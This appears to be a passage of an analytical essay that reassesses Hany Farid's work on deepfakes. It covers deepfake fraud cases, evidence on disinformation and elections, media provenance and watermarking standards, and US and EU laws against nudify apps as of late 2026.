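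Farid's larger case needs correcting. In the review, an imposter with a cloned voice phones a bank in the United Arab Emirates and persuades a teller to transfer $35 million. Farid repeated this account to the Senate in 2024. Commsrisk's *Cloned Voice of Company Director Used for $35mn Bank Theft* quotes the US court filing that made the case public, in which the person deceived is the victim company's branch manager, not a bank teller. Forbes, in a report that cur.at reproduces, places him in Hong Kong, working for a Japanese company. The Emirates were involved because investigators in Dubai led the inquiry. Forbes updated its report in May 2023, after the Emirati foreign ministry told it that the company was Japanese.

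The term "branch manager" probably caused some of the confusion, because it sounds like a job in a bank. Commsrisk says in its introduction that the thieves fooled the company's "banker", but the filing directly below describes something else.

The filing also shows that much of the deception didn't involve the voice. The manager received emails that seemed to come from the director, then more from a supposed lawyer, including a letter authorising the lawyer to act. The lawyer asked for the money. The claim that the thieves had cloned the director's voice comes from the Emirati investigators, and neither report gives technical evidence for it.

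By 2024 thieves were using deepfake video. Fortune (2024) reports that an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based design and engineering firm, joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. He had been suspicious but set his doubts aside and sent $25.6 million in 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud when he checked with the company.

In all three cases the victim worked in a branch or subsidiary and believed the instructions came from senior people in the company. Someone in that position may be used to taking orders from a distance and may not know the director's voice or manner well. It would be harder to fool someone who shares an office with the person being imitated.

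Deepfake fraud also targets individuals. Farid told the Senate about a mother who in 2023 heard what sounded like her teenage daughter in distress, and then a supposed kidnapper demanding $50,000. The girl was safe at home. He also lists fake celebrity endorsements, such as Tom Hanks advertising a dental plan and Taylor Swift giving away cookware. His prediction that fraud would grow has held up in that the methods have spread from company phone calls to video meetings, advertisements and scams on families. These cases don't show how much money people lose in total, or how much they would have lost to ordinary scams anyway.

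### Disinformation without deepfakes

Farid was more cautious than many writers at the time about linking deepfakes to disinformation. He argued that disinformation had so far relied on cheap fakes, misattribution fakes and recommendation algorithms, which promote whatever keeps people on a site. A widely shared video made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seem drunk. News reports often called it a deepfake, but someone had slowed the original footage by 25%. The QAnon conspiracy theory, about a cabal of Satan-worshipping child traffickers plotting against Trump, spread through social media posts. In a 2020 poll, 17% of Americans believed it and 37% were unsure.

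He also says that in May 2020, 20% of the US public believed that Bill Gates planned to use COVID-19 to introduce compulsory vaccination with tracking microchips. In his 2024 testimony, he gives 28% as the American figure and 20% as the figure from surveys across several world regions, including the United States. The review seems to have presented the international figure as the American one. The correction slightly strengthens his point, since more Americans believed the story without any deepfake to support it.

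These polls show that a bizarre belief can become common without sophisticated fakes. Farid also argues that recommendation algorithms were responsible, but the polls do not show this, and the review cites one of his earlier essays to support it.

Farid describes two experiments that he says contradict each other on whether a deepfake would make a false story more convincing. Sundar, Molina and Cho (2021) found that people in India considered false stories more credible, and were more willing to share them, when the stories came as video rather than audio or text. People in cities were somewhat less likely to believe or share them. But in the experiment by Groh and colleagues with statements by Biden and Trump, people were better at telling real statements from fake ones from video than from a transcript.

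The two results may be compatible, because the Indian study measured how far people believed and shared false stories, while the American one measured how well people separated true statements from false ones. Video could make an unfamiliar lie more believable but also give people more cues for judging a statement when they know the speaker well. If so, a deepfake of a local official might be more dangerous than one of a president.

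Ching and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that "speculation and scare mongering" had far outpaced the research. Of the 2,004 papers they started with, only 22 tested how viewing deepfakes affects beliefs, memories or behaviour, or what influences those effects. Together, these studies did not establish that deepfakes persuade people more than other kinds of misinformation do. Many could not have, because they did not compare deepfakes with other misinformation, such as false news articles.

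This is a fair criticism of confident predictions, including some dating from 2018, but it is weaker as reassurance. A study without a comparison group can't show whether deepfakes are especially persuasive. The search ended in April 2024, so the studies used older fakes, and participants typically gave their reactions immediately after viewing. A deepfake can also do harm without being more persuasive than an article, if it reaches people who would never have read the article.

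### Ukraine and the false mayor

In March 2022, during the Russian invasion of Ukraine, hackers put a deepfake of Zelenskyy surrendering on a Ukrainian news website, and a similar message ran along the bottom of a television channel. The deepfake failed quickly because it was crude, the Ukrainian government had warned people to expect it, and Zelenskyy himself denied it. Many reports blamed Russia, but Twomey and colleagues found no significant evidence of who was behind it. They think the hack is the more worrying part, because people often judge a video by where they find it, and this one appeared on a genuine news site.

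Most of the other fakes from early in the war support Farid's view that most fakery relies on simple methods. Ukraine's own defence ministry shared video-game footage as if it showed a real fighter jet. A photograph supposedly showing Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv, at the front with a machine gun came from a training session in 2021, according to Human Rights Watch. Ukraine also released a video of Paris under bombardment, which Twomey and colleagues say was made with computer graphics. It ended with a message that it was not real. Farid sympathised with the motive but feared that the video would help people who wanted to deny real evidence of Russian war crimes.

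The case that Farid uses to show that live deepfakes had arrived also involved Klitschko. In June 2022 Franziska Giffey, the mayor of Berlin, had a video call with someone posing as him, and Farid writes that she spent 15 minutes talking to a deepfake. Public doubts about this had emerged three months before his review appeared. Meyer (2022), in *A faked version of Kyiv leader Klitschko fooled mayors across Europe*, reports that the journalist Daniel Laufer had compared five published images from the calls with a real interview that Klitschko gave that April. All five matched frames of the interview, including the facial expressions. Klitschko's head also moved in front of a complicated background without the flaws that a live deepfake would probably have left around it. Laufer suggested that the imposters had cut the interview into short clips and played them in a suitable order during the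 call, relying on people to blame any jumps on the connection.

Twomey and colleagues also think re-edited clips are likely, but consider a lip sync possible, which would count as a deepfake under Farid's definition. The matching expressions make a lip sync less likely, though five still images are not enough to be certain. Two Russian comedians claimed responsibility without explaining how they did it. They had earlier posed as the Russian opposition politician Leonid Volkov in a call that was also taken for a deepfake, but they had used make-up and careful camera angles.

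The call was probably a cheap fake, but it fooled the mayor of Vienna, who issued a press release about the conversation. Florian Gallwitz, a computer scientist, suggested that politicians preferred to blame a deepfake because being fooled by advanced technology is less embarrassing than falling for a clumsy trick. This resembles the liar's dividend, except that the victim is the one using deepfakes as an excuse.

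### Elections

No single deepfake seems to have decided a democratic election, according to Pawelec (2025), a researcher at a German centre for ethics in the sciences. She thinks deepfakes could distort elections but says it is hardly possible to trace the effect of any one of them. In her view, they mostly reinforce narratives or circulate as memes. She also cites a German survey from September 2025 in which 15% of respondents said they had once believed a deepfake, and 15% of those said it had led them to vote the wrong way. That is just over 2% of all respondents, more than Yoon's winning margin. But people are poor judges of why they voted a certain way, the figure excludes those who never discovered they had been fooled, and mistakes in favour of different parties would partly cancel out.

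Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections, and 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The total was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 elections, but the 2024 figure was only about $60,000, so the comparison mostly shows how little campaigns had used the technology before.

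The advertisements do not seem to have worked very well. The Republicans suffered heavy losses, and James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race in Texas. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, adds that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI. The election results are about the best real-world evidence sceptics have against the idea that deepfakes can easily swing an election. They don't rule out an effect, because nobody knows how Talarico would have done without the deepfakes. After the vote, Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, still regarded the effectiveness of AI in elections as an open question.

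Deepfake tools are now fairly easy to access. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) describes tests of popular chatbots by the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York. The chatbots consistently argued against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated media, even their own. Further tests in October found that safeguards against making false election images were still inadequate.

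Ahmed also mentions an Iranian operation that OpenAI had just exposed. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false but plausible news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world, some of which published them. Farid left AI-written text out of his review, but the operation fits his argument about disinformation quite well.

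## What the article recommends and what has been done

Farid makes his recommendations in the 2022 review in a short section on provenance and a page of closing thoughts. He wants the people who create and publish media, rather than viewers, to be responsible for verifying it, and he wants the makers of generators to mark the generators' output. He asks researchers to consider whether a tool should exist before they build it, and to add safeguards before they release it. He also wants people to treat deepfakes as one of many online harms, including child exploitation, terrorism, drug sales and invasions of privacy.

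### Records of where media come from

Farid calls it "somewhat unreasonable" to leave billions of users to sort fact from fiction by themselves. Given how badly people and software do with unfamiliar fakes, it is hard to disagree. Under the alternative he describes, a photograph or video carries a verifiable record from the camera to the screen:

1. When someone takes a picture, the camera app calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file. Changing even one pixel produces a different code. The app can also record who took the picture, when and where.
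2. Editing software adds its own entry to the record, because a legitimate crop changes the hash just as a forgery does.
3. The publisher attaches a date, source and description, then cryptographically signs a hash of the whole package. The signature goes on a central "trust list".
4. The viewer's browser or media player compares the signature with the list and reports whether they match.

Separate groups worked on the two ends of this chain. Adobe, *The New York Times* and Twitter founded the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019 to work on recording, and by 2022 it had more than 700 members. The BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, Microsoft and *The New York Times* founded Project Origin in 2020 to work on publication. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) combined their work in 2021 and released the first version of its open technical standard in January 2022. The two older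 groups now mainly promote adoption of the standard.

Provenance could help identify real photographs presented with a false time or place, which contain no artefacts for a deepfake detector to find. A capture record for the picture of Vitali Klitschko with a machine gun would have dated it to 2021, before the invasion. But a valid record doesn't establish that the scene was real, because someone could photograph a deepfake displayed on a good screen and get a valid record for that photograph.

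Farid says the approach will need broad adoption by creators, publishers and social media companies. Adoption matters because a missing record means little while most genuine media lack one. Suppose that 1% of videos are fake, that no fakes have a record, and that a share *r* of real videos do. A missing record then multiplies the odds that a video is fake by 1/(1 − *r*). If 10% of real videos have records, a video without one has a 1.1% chance of being fake, up from 1%. The chance is about 9% at 90% adoption and reaches 50% only at 99%. Until adoption is that high, records are mostly useful for confirming that an item is genuine.

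Anyone can also strip out the records, because they are stored in data attached to the file. Farid therefore suggests that generators also embed a watermark in the image, sound or video itself, which would let investigators trace a fake to the system that made it. In his 2024 Senate testimony, he adds a third layer, software that extracts a distinctive signature from the content and can use it to recognise the item after someone removes the record.

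These measures only work on generators whose makers cooperate. Farid told the Senate that the early caution of Google and OpenAI became largely irrelevant once Stability AI and Elon Musk's Grok took a much looser approach. There is also some evidence that watermarks had little effect in 2026 even at the large companies. In the Brennan Center tests that Ahmed described, most popular chatbots could not recognise AI-generated media, including their own. A chatbot that can check for its own company's watermark should at least recognise that company's images, so either the images had no usable watermark or the chatbots did not look for one.

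The European Union now requires companies to mark AI-generated output. Companies whose generative systems were on the EU market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking it in a form that software can read, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It is too early to know how many companies comply. The duty covers only the half of Farid's proposal that deals with synthetic content, since marking fakes does not create a record for genuine photographs.

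The main privacy objection is that a record could expose a photographer working somewhere dangerous. The Content Authenticity Initiative addresses this by letting creators choose between attribution and anonymity. An anonymous record can still show that nobody has altered a picture since it was taken, but viewers must trust a stranger about what the picture shows. A central trust list also raises the question of who decides whose signatures belong on it. Farid notes that a blockchain, a ledger with no central keeper, could store the hashes instead. That would make the entries harder to change but would not help viewers decide which photographers to believe.

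Farid had a financial interest in this part of the review and disclosed it on the last page. He was a paid adviser to Truepic, a company that contributes to C2PA, and sat on C2PA's steering committee in that role. He later co-founded GetReal, which detects deepfakes. In his Senate testimony, he recommended that every AI generation service adopt C2PA's standard, but the biography included there mentions no company ties. He may have disclosed them to the Senate committee separately. He has had a stake in both provenance and detection, so his interests do not all favour one solution. But both kinds of company benefit when people worry about deepfakes, so his estimates of how serious the problem is deserve a little more scrutiny than his explanations of how the technology works.

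### What researchers should do

In 2022 Farid called academic researchers the main force behind deepfake technology. He cited facial recognition as a warning, because academics had developed it for decades with little thought for the consequences. Companies and governments then deployed systems that were biased by race and gender, and Clearview AI's use of the technology violated people's privacy.

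In an example closer to deepfakes, Farid told the Senate that Berkeley researchers had released pix2pix, open-source software that transforms one kind of image into another, such as a daytime scene into a night-time one. Someone used it to build DeepNude, the $50 undressing app. Farid says the creators of pix2pix "could and should have foreseen" this. He wants peer reviewers to consider ethical and safety concerns before publication, researchers to weigh the benefits of open release against the risks, and universities to require mathematics and engineering students to study more ethics, history and philosophy.

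It is not obvious what the pix2pix researchers should have done, other than keep the code private. Their software was a general tool, and anyone with the source code for such a tool can usually remove its safeguards. Farid's advice better suits projects with an obvious abusive use, such as inserting a real person's face into a video. Peer review is also a weaker check now that companies such as Google and OpenAI make many of the leading generators and can release them without an academic paper.

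### The longer list of 2024

The Senate testimony is much closer to a policy programme. It follows harmful content from creation through distribution to the people who see it, and asks something of nearly everyone involved:

- Generators should check requests with a language model and then check the finished image or video, in case something harmful has got through.
- Companies that offer generators should identify their customers, as banks do. This would discourage abuse and help investigators.
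- Social media companies should share a database of known non-consensual sexual imagery, so that an image removed from one site cannot reappear on another. They already do this for child abuse and terrorist material.
- Advertisers should refuse to appear beside such material, and payment companies such as Visa, MasterCard and PayPal should not serve sites that mainly host or produce it.
- Hosting and network companies should also take more responsibility for the sites they serve.
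- Congress should revise Section 230, the 1996 provision that largely protects online platforms from liability for what their users post.

Farid offers some evidence for the proposal about payments. He says financial companies brought about change at PornHub over child abuse material, and at Backpage over sex trafficking, by withholding their services. This approach doesn't require anyone to find each image, and it can reach a site in a country whose police are uninterested. It also gives a few private companies a lot of power over what stays online. Farid acknowledges that asking infrastructure companies to intervene is "more fraught", but does not say the same of payment companies.

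Identifying customers is harder to reconcile with the review's concern for anonymous photographers. A dissident might use a synthetic face or voice to avoid being recognised, and a company that knew her identity could be forced to reveal it. The case for identifying customers is much easier to make for an undressing app.

Farid recommends that families agree on a code word for emergency phone calls. This is probably the most immediately useful idea on the list, because it works however good voice clones become. He also wants schools to teach children how to check facts and recognise disinformation. He thinks existing laws on fraud and child abuse material are sufficient, and that the problems are limited police resources and inaction by the largest platforms.

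### American laws

The laws that Farid listed in 2022 mostly punished people who shared sexual images. In 2019 Virginia extended an earlier law to make it illegal to share a nude picture of someone without permission, whether the picture was real or fake. California, Hawaii and New York had similar restrictions. Australia extended its law to synthetic images in 2021, and offenders could face criminal charges and fines. Farid doubted that legislation could curb the abuse, and quoted the actress Scarlett Johansson, a frequent target, who called the legal route "a useless pursuit". In 2024 he repeated the quotation but was somewhat more favourable to legislation, calling it necessary though not sufficient. He also noted that the United States still had no federal law on the subject.

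Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025. James Strahler, the first person sentenced under it, received 15 years in prison, according to Cole (2026) in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. His crimes involved real as well as AI-generated sexual images, and he threatened numerous victims with violence, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone would get for deepfakes alone.

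Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required platforms to give victims a way to request the removal of an image, and to take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, as JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) explains. Because this covers only identical copies, a victim may have to make a new request if someone crops the picture or generates another from the same photograph.

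The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty. Soon after it took effect, the agency sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools similar to DeepNude. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* reports that the maximum penalty is $53,088 per offence and that the FTC told the websites to stop offering the tools. The FTC's template letter is narrower, stating that staff have reason to believe the site has not met the Act's requirements for removing images. A nudify site could apparently meet those requirements and stay in business.

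In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how victims can report a platform that misses the deadline. The Justice Department has gone further by seizing some websites that carried fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

Minnesota tried to ban the nudifying technology itself, and in July 2026 Musk's company xAI sued to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), a writer on technology and free speech who strongly dislikes both the apps and Grok, thinks xAI has a good case because the law is far too broad. Farid had predicted this kind of challenge, but to the laws against deceptive election deepfakes that Minnesota and California passed in 2024.

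### The European ban

Farid recommended the EU's Digital Services Act, along with British and Australian laws, as a model for the United States. European researchers have since criticised EU law. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) object that it sets no fixed deadline for removing sexual deepfakes, while the United States and Britain require removal within 48 hours. They add that the EU's rules apply only after the harm is done, rely on victims to find and report the images, and place the strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the material is on small sites, often offshore.

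The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and report that 50 were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the parliament. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images of them online at the time. The phrase also covers search results for pages where the content may have disappeared or never existed. The one-in-six figure therefore better measures how many women these sites target by name than how many they depict. Some search results remained after the pages they pointed to were gone, including pages on domains that authorities had seized, so the researchers want search engines to delete all results for a seized site.

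Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned selling, supplying or using AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. Its guidelines on how the ban applies are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

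Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the first day of the ban. The sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including 6.3 million from the EU. The tenth site, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Green members of the European Parliament, who want stricter enforcement, commissioned the research.

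One day is too short to judge the ban, but most of these sites had not left before it began, despite the threat of a large fine. Some of the companies Farid wanted to involve were still helping them. Mantzarlis found that the sites relied on Cloudflare and Google, and that the platform behind one of them was advertising on Meta. At least two sites sent users' photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, which Alibaba publishes for anyone to download. If those labels are accurate, rules for the big commercial generators will not be enough.

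Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that the ban allows systems with adequate technical safeguards against making such material. Whether a site is allowed therefore depends largely on whether its safeguards work, which is difficult to test. Most of the sites appear to rely on users confirming that they have consent. To avoid using a real person's photograph, Mantzarlis uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six displayed a nude for free. But the ban protects identifiable people, and the person in the picture did not exist, so a site could in principle accept it and still refuse a picture of a real woman who had not consented. Nothing Mantzarlis found suggests that these sites do. He proposes that regulators get full access to how the sites process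 photographs, or that the law protect testers who use real photographs donated for the purpose.
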